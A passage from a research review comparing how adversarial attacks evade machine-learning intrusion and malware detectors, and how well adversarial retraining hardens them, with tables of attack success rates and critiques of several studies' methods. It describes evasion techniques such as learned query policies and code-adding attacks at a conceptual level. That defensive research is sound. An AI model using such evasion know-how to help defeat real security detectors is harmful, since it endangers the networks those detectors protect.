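The attack adds pieces of code from harmless apps to the malware and removes nothing. A neural network, called the policy, takes the app's current features as input and selects whether to add another piece or submit the app to the detector. The detector returns a verdict of benign or malicious, without a score. During training on the surrogate, the policy received a large reward for each evasion and a small penalty for each addition and each detected submission, so it learned to evade the detector with few of either. McFadden and colleagues knew in advance how each piece of code changes the features, and they evaluated the attack on the resulting feature lists.

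They then used the policy in two ways. In one, it produced apps that evaded the surrogate, and the target then classified the finished apps. In the other, the policy attacked the target directly and could submit each app up to twenty times. Both used the same policies, pieces of code and surrogates. The table gives the attack success rates in percent.

| Difference between surrogate and target | Stored examples | Policy with up to 20 queries | Average queries used |
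|---|---|---|---|
| Training apps only | 59.4 | 96.6 | 3.6 |
| Training period | 59.4 | 96.6 | 3.6 |
| Architecture | 44.7 | 87.4 | 5.8 |
| Feature space | 42.5 | 78.8 | 7.6 |
| Architecture, feature space and training period | 41.3 | 73.0 | 8.5 |
| All 1,764 pairings | 43.3 | 78.8 | 7.4 |

A different training period did not reduce the attacker's success in either mode. A different architecture reduced the success of the stored examples more than that of the policy, widening the gap from 37 to 43 points. This is probably because the policy had already learned how each addition changes the features and only had to find the new detector's decision boundary. A different feature space reduced the policy's success more, since some of its additions no longer change the features that the target uses. When all three differed, the gap was still 32 points.

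The gap could be even wider for individual detectors. Against DRMD, a detector trained by reinforcement learning, stored examples from the most dissimilar surrogates succeeded 4.2% of the time, while the policy succeeded 41.1% of the time. A tester with only the stored set would have reported a robust accuracy of about 96%.

McFadden and colleagues also ran a version that randomly chose what to add and when to submit. With twenty queries, it evaded detection 59.4% of the time over all pairings, so even random choices with feedback beat the carefully made stored examples. Learning added another 19 percentage points. The learned policy overtook the stored examples within three queries on average, so an attacker limited to one or two attempts would gain little from it, and a stored set is a reasonable model of such an attacker. The relevant test therefore depends on how much access the attacker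 has. Zaro notes that a deployed intrusion detector usually reveals less than a query attack like SimBA assumes.

Stored adversarial Windows malware also transfers poorly between detectors. In *On the Robustness of Malware Detectors to Adversarial Samples*, Salman, Zhao and colleagues (2024) altered programs to evade one of three detectors and found that the altered programs generally did poorly against the other two. They conclude that a majority vote among the detectors would weaken such attacks. However, each program was designed to evade only one detector, and the *REPLICANT* results are a reason not to assume that the vote would give the same protection against an attacker who can query it and see its results.

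The 78.8% is not an upper limit either. McFadden and colleagues note that their rates depend on the dataset and the available pieces of code. The same attack also succeeded more often on newer malware, 70.0% of the time on samples from the target's training year and 95.4% on samples from three years later, even though the test included only samples that the detectors caught before alteration.

### Infeasible changes, weak attacks and blocked gradients

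Infeasible changes to samples tend to make a detector look weaker than it is. Vitorino (2023) writes in *Realistic Adversarial Machine Learning to improve Network Intrusion Detection* that a successful adversarial attack is not guaranteed to be a successful cyber-attack. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) argues that success rates in feature space systematically overestimate those that attackers can achieve with real traffic.

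The size of this error varies. Zaro checked the altered flows against eight rules that all genuine flows obey, such as bytes per second being equal to total bytes divided by duration. Depending on the attack and budget, 74% to 93% of the altered flows broke at least one rule. Zaro then repeated the attacks, recalculating the dependent features after every step. At a budget of 0.5, the convolutional network's detection rate under SimBA rose from 18.7% to 20.7%, well within the variation between runs, and the other detectors' rates changed even less. So although most of the original altered flows were impossible, that was not why they evaded detection. Even when a flow's numbers are consistent, there may be no sequence of packets that would produce them.

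Conversely, a detector looks better than it is when the test forbids changes that real attackers can make. Zaro's attacker could not alter the server's replies or certain protocol flags. Zaro suspects that the tree-based detectors rely on those features, which would explain their high scores, but did not verify this.

Weak attack settings also make a detector look more robust than it is, because attacks with too few steps or a poor search method fail. AdvDroidZero, one of the attacks that McFadden and colleagues used for comparison, evaded detection 51.8% of the time when choosing from 662 possible changes, but only 34.7% when choosing from the full set of several thousand. More options can't make evasion harder for an ideal attacker, so the drop shows only that AdvDroidZero searched the larger set poorly. REPLICANT's success rose from 76.6% to 95.5% when it was given the same larger set.

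*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes testing the attack itself by running it, unchanged, on a copy of the defence modified to be vulnerable. If the attack fails there too, its failure against the real defence means little. A simpler check is to run the attack for longer and see whether the score changes. When Zaro increased SimBA's passes over the features from two to five, detection by the tree ensembles stayed at 99.7% and 99.2%.

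A gradient attack can also be weak because the model blocks its gradients. FGSM and PGD use the gradient to choose a direction. If the output is flat around a sample, or changes in sudden steps, the gradient is zero or misleading and the attack fails, even though a somewhat larger change would fool the detector. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, attacked several defences of the time with gradient-free searches and reduced their accuracy to near zero. Two common warning signs are that a model withstands gradient attacks but fails on examples made against another model, and that a query attack does better than a gradient attack with full knowledge of the model. In Zaro's experiments, the fourth detector, a transformer network, flagged 82.4% of flows under white-box PGD and 66.7% under SimBA, a query attack. The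 difference in samples may explain part of this gap, but PGD alone would have been a poor basis for judging that network.

### What a test without retraining is good for

A test-only study can rank detectors if they all face the same attacker, with the same permitted changes and the same budget, but the ranking may not hold outside those conditions. In Zaro's study, the random forest was far more robust than the convolutional network. Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026) found the reverse in *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, which used traffic from connected household and industrial devices. Their forest was 99.98% accurate on clean data and lost 73 percentage points at the smallest budget, while their neural network kept 95.5%. They attribute the forest's drop to the abrupt thresholds in decision trees, but Zaro's certified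 results show that trees can be robust.

Differences in set-up could explain the disagreement. Raj and colleagues kept flow identifiers, port numbers and timestamps as features and let the attack change them, whereas Zaro removed them before training. Raj and colleagues also measured accuracy over twelve classes, so mistaking a port scan for another attack counts as a failure even though it would raise an alarm. They generated the adversarial examples for the forest by attacking the neural network, which resisted them well. This suggests that the forest was sensitive to small shifts in general more than to a clever attack.

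Changing only the attack can reorder the detectors. When surrogate and target matched, the Android detector RAMDA went from second hardest of seven to evade under an older greedy attack, with a 64.5% evasion rate, to easiest under REPLICANT, with a 99.9% rate.

A robustness ranking also doesn't measure how well models handle other kinds of difficult data. Atif and Ali found XGBoost and RoBERTa statistically tied on ordinary test data. RoBERTa led by about 17 F1 points on adversarial flows, but XGBoost led by 15 points on clean traffic from a different network. Zaro's random forest and XGBoost both flagged 99.7% of altered flows in the worst case at perturbation budgets up to 0.2. When Zaro tested them on an attack family left out of the training data, the random forest caught 76.2% of attacks on average and XGBoost caught 40.2%.

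Results broken down by attack type or feature are often more useful than the overall score. Raj and colleagues report that F1 fell by up to 78% for reconnaissance attacks, which probe a network for openings, but by only 0.04% for password guessing under similar conditions. Testers can measure the effect of different features by letting the adversarial attack alter one group at a time. In the two-feature example above, lowering *v* alone was enough to defeat detector A, which shows that A relies too heavily on *v*.

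These results help a defender decide whether to retrain. If a feasible attack often succeeds, the defender has a reason to act and a first batch of examples to train on, but will need new attacks to test the retrained model. A low success rate is harder to use, because the attack may have been weak. For Zaro's convolutional network, the decision depends on how much an attacker can change the features. If an attacker can change typical features fivefold without breaking the attack, most flows get past the network, and hardening it is clearly worth trying. If the attacker can at most double them, the network still catches about 91% of flows under Zaro's strongest attack, and the defender has to weigh the drawbacks of retraining against the risk of missing at least 9%.

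## How do retrained and unretrained intrusion detectors compare?

Retraining usually makes an intrusion detector much harder to evade with attacks like those in its new training data. How much it helps depends on how weak the detector was before and on how researchers test it afterwards.

The broadest comparison is Alatawi's, from September 2026. It used NF-UQ-NIDS, which merges flow records from several public collections and covers 20 types of attack. Alatawi ran eight adversarial attacks on one neural network and tested the altered flows on that network and 14 other detectors. Alatawi then retrained the detectors on a mix of clean and adversarial flows and tested them on further flows from the same eight attacks.

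### Fifteen detectors before retraining

The unretrained detectors' average recall fell from 0.87 on clean attacks to 0.67 on the mixed test set, which implies an average attack success rate of 0.56. Each detector's rate can be calculated from its recall and the set sizes. LightGBM, which builds an ensemble of decision trees, caught 98% of the 230,879 clean attacks, or about 226,000 flows, and 87% of the mixed set, or about 379,000. The difference of about 153,000 is 75% of the 205,224 adversarial flows, so the attack success rate against LightGBM was about 0.25. The last column of the table uses the same calculation.

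| Detector | Recall, clean attacks | Recall, mixed set | Implied attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The neural network under attack | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Quadratic discriminant analysis | 0.97 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| Random forest | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| XGBoost | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| Multilayer perceptron (another neural network) | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
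| LightGBM | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Average of all fifteen | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Rounding in the published recalls could shift these rates by up to 0.02. The Robustness Index also supports an average attack success rate of 0.56 rather than the 0.41 in Alatawi's abstract. The index is the mean of balanced accuracy, macro F1 and one minus the attack success rate. With the published averages of 0.79 for balanced accuracy and 0.80 for macro F1, a success rate of 0.56 gives the published index of 0.68, while 0.41 would give 0.73.

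The adversarial examples worked best on the network they were made for. Among the other detectors, similarity to that network was a poor predictor of vulnerability. The other neural network resisted fairly well, while quadratic discriminant analysis, a much simpler statistical method, did almost as badly as the targeted network. The figure for linear discriminant analysis largely reflects ordinary errors, since that detector also missed 57% of the unmodified attacks.

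### Results by attack

Retraining lowered the average attack success rate from 0.56 to 0.25, a reduction of about 55%. (Alatawi gives the reduction as 44.46%, but that is roughly the share of the original rate that remained.) A retrained ensemble of LightGBM models lowered the rate to 0.03. Combining detectors without retraining them barely changed the average rate. Attacks on three such ensembles, built from the best detectors on clean data, had success rates of 0.52, 0.55 and 0.60.

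| Attack | Unretrained ensembles | Retrained single detectors | Retrained LightGBM ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0 |
| FGSM | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0 |
| CW∞ | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0 |
| Average of all eight attacks | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.03 |

CW∞ is the version of the Carlini-Wagner attack that keeps the largest change to any single feature small. It was among the weakest attacks on the unretrained detectors, yet it fooled the retrained ones 39% of the time. An unretrained ensemble resisted it better than these retrained detectors did. ZOO, a query-based attack, fooled the retrained detectors even more often, 44% of the time. It also fooled the retrained ensemble 27% of the time. The other seven attacks never fooled that ensemble, so ZOO accounts for all of the 0.03 average attack success rate against it.

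CW∞ may have remained effective because its examples look less distinctive. Alatawi's model for identifying the attack behind each adversarial flow had its lowest F1, 0.93, on CW∞. That explanation doesn't work for ZOO, which the same model recognised almost perfectly. However, the model only had to distinguish ZOO flows from other adversarial flows, so they could still resemble normal traffic.

### How far to trust the comparison

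In the drop from 0.56 to 0.03, the first figure is the average attack success rate across fifteen detectors, and the second is the rate for an ensemble built from the best of them. Alatawi chose LightGBM because it had the highest Robustness Index on the test set after retraining, 0.95. A fairer starting point is LightGBM's success rate before retraining, 0.25. That equals the average for the retrained detectors, so choosing a good model mattered about as much as retraining an average one. Retraining also helped LightGBM before Alatawi combined several models, since an index of 0.95 implies an attack success rate of at most about 0.16 against a single retrained LightGBM model.

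The retrained detectors also had an extra class, "adversarial", that the unretrained ones lacked. Because of this, balanced accuracy, which rose only from 0.79 to 0.82, can't be compared between the two groups, though attack success rates still can. A retrained detector with only the original two classes would have shown how much of the gain came from the new data and how much from the new class. An attacker who knows about the new class can also try to evade it.

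The test also favours the retrained detectors. They faced the same eight attacks they had trained on. Alatawi generated all the adversarial flows using the original neural network and made none against the retrained detectors, which may have different weaknesses. The 820,903 adversarial flows for training and 205,224 for testing also fit an 80/20 split of a single pool. If Alatawi split such a pool at random, the training and test sets could contain versions of the same original flow altered by different attacks.

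Alatawi altered features rather than packets, so some of the adversarial flows may be impossible to send. They may also be unusually easy to learn, since the model that names the attack had an F1 of 1.00 on four of the eight attacks.

Alatawi gives results on clean data alone for the unretrained detectors but not for the retrained ones. With these set sizes, the retrained ensemble's macro F1 of 0.98 still allows a false-alarm rate of up to about 3%, or about 30,000 false alarms among the million normal flows in the test.

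### Separate tests and repeated attacks

An earlier study of car networks kept the tests apart more clearly. Zenden, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Resilience of Machine Learning-Based IDS for Automotive Networks*, examined messages on the CAN bus, the internal network through which a car's small computers communicate. They divided the messages at random into set A (60%) and sets B and C (20% each), then altered the attack messages in B and C to produce B′ and C′. After training four detectors on A, they ran three tests:

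- Baseline: the original detectors on B and C.
- Exposure: the same detectors on B′ and C′.
- Defence: detectors retrained on B′, tested on C and C′.

The altered messages impaired three of the four detectors, but had almost no effect on those three after retraining. In the third test, which included clean data, retraining slightly increased false alarms for the simplest neural network and made a voting ensemble slightly worse on clean messages. Zenden and colleagues did not retrain the fourth detector, which learns the normal sequence of messages and flags departures from it, because it already resisted most altered messages.

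Zenden and colleagues also limited the changes to suit each attack. Flooding the bus, for instance, requires sending messages with low identification numbers at a high rate, so the altered flood messages kept their timing and low numbers. One apparent success came from a detector's design. That detector read only the identification numbers, so attacks that altered only the contents of messages did not change its input. The study covered a single car model from 2010. Zenden and colleagues made all their altered messages against one unretrained network and left attacks on the retrained detectors for later work.

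In *An Adversarial Robustness Benchmark for Enterprise Network Intrusion Detection*, Vitorino, Silva and colleagues (2024) trained four kinds of tree ensemble on 24 features, nearly all of them measures of timing. To harden detectors, they added one mildly altered copy of each malicious flow to the training data. They then repeated the attack in a stronger form, running it separately against each detector with up to 15 rounds of changes. The attack keeps related features consistent with one another.

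On CICIDS2017, all four unhardened detectors had an F1 above 89% on clean data and below 0.1% under attack. After hardening, recall under attack was about 60% for one detector and above 73% for the others, and false alarms fell below 0.40%. So even a simple form of retraining let detectors that had missed nearly every attack catch most of them. But at least one flow in four still got past some of these detectors, which is much worse than the 0.03 for Alatawi's ensemble. The data and attacks differ, but part of the gap may exist because these attacks targeted each hardened detector directly.

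A retrained detector can perform very differently on adversarial examples made before retraining and those made after it. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems and Defense Mechanisms* (2022), Zhang, Costa-Pérez and Patras retrained three neural networks on almost 3.5 million adversarial flows. Between 38% and 53% of the examples that had fooled each network before retraining still fooled it afterwards. New attacks on the retrained networks succeeded only about 6% of the time on average.

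The old examples did better than the new ones, but the two rates start from different flows. The old examples had all succeeded before, so their success rate before retraining was 100% by definition. The new attacks started from malicious flows in general and had succeeded at most 35.7% of the time before retraining. The new attacks also faced stricter limits on which features could change. One exception to the averages was a query-based attack that became 12.5 percentage points more successful against one network after retraining. On clean data, Zhang and colleagues found that recall rose and precision fell slightly, which suggests that the networks had become more likely to raise an alarm.

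### When retraining appears to help little

Olukola and Rahimi (2026) report in *AMDS* that adversarial retraining had almost no benefit. They trained six detectors that vote on each flow, then retrained them on equal amounts of clean data and PGD examples. Accuracy averaged over seven attacks was 80.9% without retraining and 80.3% with it.

The breakdown by attack largely explains this. Against the main version of PGD, the unretrained ensemble was already 95.9% accurate, so retraining could add little and raised accuracy to 96.5%. The average is low mainly because of two other attacks, one that adds random noise to every feature and one that adds a fixed offset. Accuracy under these was 54.5% and 49.1% before retraining, and fell by about one point or less afterwards. The fixed offset was a different kind of change from those in the retraining examples and a larger one, at 0.05 standard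 deviations compared with at most 0.02.

On clean data, retraining reduced the false alarm rate from 1.7% to 0.7%. The clean test flows were all benign, so these rates follow from accuracy, which rose from 98.3% to 99.3%. Macro F1 fell from 49.6% to 33.2%, but this does not indicate more false alarms. Macro F1 averages over classes and includes a zero for each attack class that the detector wrongly predicts. The published figures are consistent with one such class before retraining and two afterwards.

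Soltani, Nejadshamsi and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, report much larger gains. They combined seven classifiers and added an autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct benign traffic and flags flows it reconstructs badly. They made adversarial examples with FGSM and with a generative adversarial network, and they describe training on examples from one attack and testing on examples from the other.

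| Data | Autoencoder | Detection rate without adversarial training | Detection rate with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | No | 72.42% | 90.29% |
| NSL-KDD | Yes | 77.80% | 92.99% |
| UNSW-NB15 | No | 86.05% | 99.78% |
| UNSW-NB15 | Yes | 86.23% | 99.97% |

Adversarial training made a far bigger difference than the autoencoder, but it is unclear which kind of traffic the detectors got better at classifying. Soltani and colleagues present the figures as evidence of robustness, but in their conclusion they report nearly the same final rates, about 92% and 99%, for unmodified traffic. They also do not state in their tables which attack each detector was trained on, so the results cannot show how well training on one attack carried over to the other.

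The results are more mixed on F1, which, unlike detection rate, accounts for false alarms. On NSL-KDD, the hardened system had the highest F1 under both attacks, though it led by less than one point under the generative attack. On UNSW-NB15, an unretrained nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a flow according to the most similar flows in its training data, had a higher F1 than the hardened system throughout. It scored 81.99% against 79.84% under the generative attack, and 81.47% against 73.62% on unmodified traffic. Soltani and colleagues therefore show that adversarial training changed their system a great deal, but not that it produced the best detector available.

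### A case where hardening left most attacks successful

*Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection* (Nasir, Javed and colleagues, 2026) used min-max adversarial training on UNSW-NB15, generating new PGD examples for each batch. The paper's own method, LARAR, also measures how far an attack shifts each layer's output and adds those shifts to the loss, using learned weights. The table gives accuracy in percent.

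| Network | Clean data | FGSM | PGD | Transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on clean data only | 94.23 | 12.47 | 8.92 | 15.34 |
| Min-max training | 94.88 | 27.00 | 28.70 | 38.29 |
| LARAR | 95.01 | 31.45 | 33.18 | 42.51 |

Hardening roughly tripled accuracy under PGD without lowering clean accuracy, but the best network still misclassified about two thirds of the PGD examples. Hardening also slowed training, with each pass through the training data taking 2.8 minutes for min-max training and 3.3 minutes for LARAR, compared with 1.2 minutes for the clean-trained network.

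These accuracies reflect false alarms as well as evasion. The clean-trained network's precision fell from 0.95 on clean data to 0.08 under PGD. The published precision and recall imply that false alarms rose from about 5 to about 92 for every 100 malicious flows. That can happen only if the attack also altered benign flows to make them look malicious, which an attacker trying to evade detection would have no reason to do.

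PGD was also weaker than its stated limit suggests. It took ten steps of 0.01, so it could move a feature by at most 0.1 from its random starting point, although the limit was 0.3. Both hardened networks did better under PGD than under FGSM, which uses the whole 0.3 in a single step. A well-configured iterated attack should do at least as much damage as a single step, so the PGD figures probably overstate the robustness of both networks.

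The clean-trained network had layers twice as wide as LARAR's, so the difference in their results is not due to hardening alone. LARAR's advantage of about four points over ordinary min-max training is also hard to attribute to its layer weights. The weights started at 1 and ended near −19, and in the published loss function a negative weight rewards a larger shift in a layer instead of penalising it. Nasir and colleagues may have improved robustness through other parts of the method, such as the extra classifiers attached to each layer.

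### Agreement between the studies and the limits of their data

Adversarial retraining tends to help most where the unretrained detector fails most often. In Vitorino and colleagues' tests, it rescued detectors that had failed almost completely, whereas Olukola and Rahimi's ensemble had little room to improve against PGD. Among Dyrmishi and colleagues' botnet detectors, the weakest gained the most from training on FENCE examples. In studies that report performance on clean data before and after retraining, the changes are mostly small, and false alarms rise in some and fall in others.

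The studies that agree are not fully independent, because they reuse the same few datasets. NF-UQ-NIDS includes flows from UNSW-NB15 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018, which other studies here use on their own. NSL-KDD is a 2009 revision of traffic simulated in the late 1990s. In most of these datasets, researchers staged the attacks on a test network, so a detector can learn patterns specific to a few attack tools and machines. A detector that is robust to altered versions of that traffic may not be robust to attacks made with other tools.

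Some of the data are also wrong. For the two days of CICIDS2017 traffic that Vitorino and colleagues used, the original release has 266,507 malicious flows and the corrected one has 106,538. Zaro removed 384,774 of about 2.1 million flows even from a corrected release, because they were exact duplicates or had identical features but conflicting labels. Only 104 web attacks remained, too few for firm conclusions about them.

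The usual random split of the data adds to the problem because it can put nearly identical flows from one attack session in both the training and test sets. Zaro measured the effect on unretrained detectors by training on the earliest 70% of each type of traffic and testing on the rest. With this split, the convolutional network's worst-case detection of altered flows, at budgets up to 0.2, fell from 90.9% to 80.3%, and its false alarm rate rose from 1.0% to 1.6%.

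When a random split puts similar flows in both the training and test sets, it can exaggerate the benefit of retraining as well as the performance of both the retrained and unretrained detectors. Both have trained on clean flows that closely resemble those in the test set, but only the retrained detector may also have trained on near-copies of the adversarial test flows.

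## How do retrained and unretrained malware detectors compare?

Retraining cut the success rate of an attack on a malware detector from 90% to 5% in one experiment and from 73% to 67% in another. In a few cases, it made detectors easier to evade. The outcome depends on the type of detector, which adversarial examples the defender trains it on, and how many.

### Early results on Android apps

The drop from 73% to 67% comes from the 2016 experiments by Grosse and colleagues described earlier. They used neural networks with two layers of 200 neurons, and 123,453 benign and 5,560 malicious Android apps. The attacker could add up to 20 entries to an app's manifest. The researchers tried 20, 100 and 250 adversarial examples for the extra epoch of training, then attacked each retrained network again.

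The effect of retraining depended on the share of malware in the training batches. At 30% or 40% malware, adding 20 or 100 adversarial examples helped, but adding 250 hurt. At 50% malware, 20 or 100 examples made hardly any difference, and 250 lowered the rate only from 69% to 68%. Grosse and colleagues suspect that the network trained on 50% malware had fitted its malware very closely and needed more adversarial examples to generalise.

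Chance may explain some of these differences. Grosse and colleagues report that the attack succeeded 73% of the time before retraining, but elsewhere in the paper they report 63% for an unretrained network of the same size, also trained on 30% malware. If both figures are right, the ten-point gap between two networks of the same design is larger than the improvement from retraining. The network's layout also made more difference than retraining did. Across all the unretrained networks, the attack succeeded between 35% and 84% of the time. The most resistant network had layers of 200 and 10 neurons, but it also flagged 5.8% of benign apps as malware, compared with 3.2% for the standard layout trained on the same share of malware.

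### Hardening a detector that reads raw bytes

Grosse and colleagues added at most a few hundred adversarial examples. Lucas, Pai and colleagues, in *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers* (2023), used about 220,000 in a full training run. Their main detector was MalConv, a neural network that reads up to two megabytes of a Windows program as raw bytes, with no features chosen by experts. Before adversarial training, it caught 96.1% of ordinary malware at a 0.1% false-alarm rate. That figure is probably inflated because the dataset excluded doubtful cases. A file counted as malicious only if at least 40 antivirus products flagged it, and as benign only if none did.

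Lucas and colleagues continued training an already trained network in batches of eight files, four clean and four adversarial. They made the adversarial files against the latest version of the network, so this was min-max adversarial training. They then ran white-box attacks on each retrained network, using 100 malicious files that it had not seen in training and repeating each attack five times. They reset every network's threshold to allow 0.1% false alarms, so that a network could not appear more robust just by flagging more files.

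| Attack | What it changes | Success before hardening | After training on random changes | After the best training on the attack itself | Ordinary malware caught after that training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disp | Moves blocks of code and fills the gaps with instructions that have no effect | 90% | 78% | 5% | 94.6% |
| IPR | Replaces or reorders instructions without changing what they do | 26% | 26% | 6% | 95.2% |
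| Kreuk | Appends bytes to the end of the file | 84% | 79% | 30% | 90.1% |

The random changes are a form of data augmentation, a common technique in image recognition, where developers crop, rotate or brighten training pictures so that a model learns to ignore such differences. Lucas and colleagues altered programs in the same ways as the attacks do, but without choosing the changes that mislead the network most. Training on these random changes barely helped, while training on chosen ones helped far more. With the same limit of five passes over each file, attacks succeeded 78% of the time after training on random Disp changes and 13% after training on chosen ones. For Disp and Kreuk, the chosen changes took at most 20% longer to make than the random ones.

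The main obstacle was computing time. The original IPR attack needed 4,424 seconds per file on average, so a full training run would have taken about 31 years if a single worker had made the examples one after another. Lucas and colleagues removed bottlenecks from the code, spread the work over more than 140 parallel workers, and stopped each attack after at most ten passes over a file instead of 200. A full run then took between one and ten days. The weaker examples turned out to be good enough. Training on a single pass of Disp brought that attack's success rate down from 90% to 30%, three passes brought it to 16% and ten passes to 9%, even though the test attacks still had up to 200 passes. (The 5% in the table is the best single result with ten passes.)

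Stronger training examples could do harm. The Kreuk result in the table comes from training on files that had grown by at most 1%. When Lucas and colleagues added examples that had grown by 3% and 5%, the network's detection of ordinary malware fell from 96% to 17%, and the Kreuk attack succeeded 94% of the time, more often than before any hardening. The network had become so poor at separating the classes that only a very high threshold kept false alarms at 0.1%, and that threshold made evasion easy. Training on larger Disp changes caused no such collapse but added little robustness.

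Longer training also helps, mainly by improving detection of ordinary malware. After 10,000 of the 55,000 batches, Disp training had cut the attack's success rate to 21% on average, but the networks caught only 89.8% of ordinary malware. By the end of training, the success rate had fallen to 14% and the networks caught 94.8%.

Lucas and colleagues also trained one network on all three attacks. Against it, Disp succeeded 14% of the time, IPR 13% and Kreuk 21%, and the network caught 91.2% of ordinary malware. Training on a single attack gave better resistance to Disp and IPR, but the combined network resisted Kreuk better than the network trained on Kreuk alone.

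One reason to take these results seriously is that Lucas and colleagues prepared 126,009 programs for alteration, whereas earlier work had applied Disp and IPR to only 200. A network that sees many altered versions of a few programs can memorise the bytes that never change and use them to recognise the programs. The test set was much smaller, with 100 files of at most 512 kilobytes, so a success rate of 5% corresponds to about five files. The attacks also worked only on 32-bit programs that were not packed, meaning that their code was not compressed or encrypted.

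### Training on a learned attack or a greedy one

Lucas and colleagues show that a version of an attack that takes less compute can work well for training. McFadden and colleagues asked which attack to train on. They hardened seven Android detectors in fifteen rounds, as described earlier, once with examples from their learned policy and once with examples from APG, an attack that originated with Pierazzi and colleagues. APG ranks the available pieces of benign code by how much each lowers the detector's score and adds the most effective ones first. Both attacks chose from the same pieces of code.

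Each hardened detector was then tested against white-box versions of both attacks, with unlimited queries. The malware came from the two years after the detector's training period. The table gives the attack success rates in percent, averaged over ten repetitions and two training periods.

| Detector | Trained on the policy, attacked by the policy | Trained on the policy, attacked by APG | Trained on APG, attacked by the policy | Trained on APG, attacked by APG |
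|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN (linear) | 9.8 | 10.1 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| SecSVM (linear, with capped weights) | 8.9 | 9.3 | 48.4 | 49.3 |
| Random forest | 1.9 | 3.7 | 77.4 | 7.8 |
| DeepDrebin (neural network) | 7.2 | 17.2 | 12.1 | 13.6 |
| RAMDA (neural network) | 16.0 | 14.0 | 86.9 | 19.6 |
| HCC (neural network) | 18.2 | 51.2 | 25.7 | 46.6 |
| DRMD (reinforcement learning) | 7.6 | 8.8 | 86.4 | 12.2 |
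| Average | 9.9 | 16.3 | 62.4 | 35.6 |

The closest figure for unretrained detectors is the 99.9% from the test over time, in which the white-box policy was fixed in advance. Compared with that figure, training on the policy's examples helped every detector a great deal, while the benefit of APG training ranged from large to none. After fifteen rounds of APG training, the linear DREBIN detector still missed every app that APG altered. The random forest caught more than 92% of those apps but missed 77.4% of the ones altered by the policy. A defender who tested this APG-trained forest only against APG would have thought it safe.

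HCC is the main exception to the good results of policy training, since APG still evaded it about half the time. Without HCC, the average would fall from 16.3% to 10.5%. For HCC and DeepDrebin, APG training defended against APG about as well as policy training did, with differences well within the variation between runs.

McFadden and colleagues attribute the gap to the variety of the training examples. APG follows a fixed rule, so it always makes the same choices for a given app and detector, and each round of hardening covers only a few of the available pieces of code. A policy that is still learning tries many combinations, partly at random, so the detector learns many ways it can be evaded.

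This could also explain why the linear detector failed. Retraining lowers the influence of the pieces of code that APG has just used, and APG then moves on to the next ones in its ranking. APG has 3,143 pieces to choose from, so fifteen rounds may be far too few to use them all.

The number of examples may have played a part too. The policy supplied about 16,200 distinct adversarial examples in the first round and about 52,000 over all fifteen rounds, with more than three quarters of them in the first five. To measure the effect of variety alone, researchers would have to train one detector on the policy's examples and another on the same number from APG. The low rates hold only for an attacker who has the same pieces of code as the defender.

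### Which factors decide the outcome

The detectors in these experiments differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell why retraining works for one and fails for another. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the causes with a framework called Rubik. They trained more than 1,000 Android detectors, varying the data, features, classifier and training settings. Testing every combination would have required about 27,000 detectors, and the work they did took more than six months of computing. They attacked the detectors with two methods limited to changes that are feasible in real apps. One was a version of the greedy attack by Pierazzi and colleagues, and the other was EvadeDroid, which uses only the detector's output and tries changes at random, keeping those that help.

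Detectors start from different levels of robustness, so Bostani and colleagues measure the gain relative to what was left to gain. If *R*(before) and *R*(after) are robust accuracy in percent before and after hardening, then:

relative gain = 100 × (*R*(after) − *R*(before)) / (100 − *R*(before))

The attack success rate is 100 − *R*, so the relative gain is the percentage by which hardening reduces that rate. For the Disp attack on MalConv, the gain is (90 − 5) / 90, or 94%. For IPR it is (26 − 6) / 26, or 77%, although the two attacks have almost the same success rate after hardening. For the best of Grosse and colleagues' networks, it is (73 − 67) / 73, or about 8%.

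#### The classifier

Bostani and colleagues compared a neural network, a linear model and a decision tree. Training on adversarial examples barely lowered the neural network's F1 on clean data, whichever kind of example was used, but could lower the linear model's sharply. The table shows F1 on clean data, in percent, before and after training on three kinds of adversarial example. PGD and JSMA change features regardless of whether a real app could have them.

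| Classifier and number of features | Before | PGD | JSMA | Greedy attack on realistic apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, 10,000 | 88.9 | 89.7 | 89.0 | 89.1 |
| Linear model, 10,000 | 86.1 | 72.6 | 82.5 | 85.1 |
| Decision tree, 10,000 | 81.4 | 79.4 | 80.8 | 82.1 |
| Neural network, 379 | 82.8 | 81.5 | 81.3 | 82.6 |
| Linear model, 379 | 71.3 | 51.8 | 54.6 | 70.9 |
| Decision tree, 379 | 79.5 | 63.8 | 72.3 | 77.5 |

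The figures are comparable only within a row, because the number of features the attack could change differs between rows. The pattern is still plausible, because a linear model has one weight per feature, so lowering a weight to stop an attack affects every app that has the feature. A neural network can treat the same feature differently depending on what else an app contains. Bostani and colleagues also suggest that a linear model has too little capacity to keep what it learned from earlier adversarial examples while it adjusts to new ones, and they advise against hardening linear models except with mild examples.

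McFadden and colleagues' results support part of this advice. Training with APG did not help their linear DREBIN detector, but policy training reduced the success rate of attacks against it to about 10%, so a linear model can become robust. Policy training also lowered the detector's F1 by eight points on clean apps from the first month of testing.

#### The features

The detectors in Rubik used either 10,000 DREBIN features, most of them 0 for any given app, or the 379 features of RAMDA. Hardening usually worked better with the smaller RAMDA set. Of 20 neural networks hardened with different limits on JSMA, 12 had a relative gain above 50% against the greedy attack with DREBIN features, and 17 did with RAMDA features. A linear model trained on EvadeDroid examples had 0.5% robustness against the greedy attack with DREBIN features and 31.7% with RAMDA features. Bostani and colleagues reason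 that a smaller feature space has fewer weak spots, so training finds a larger share of them.

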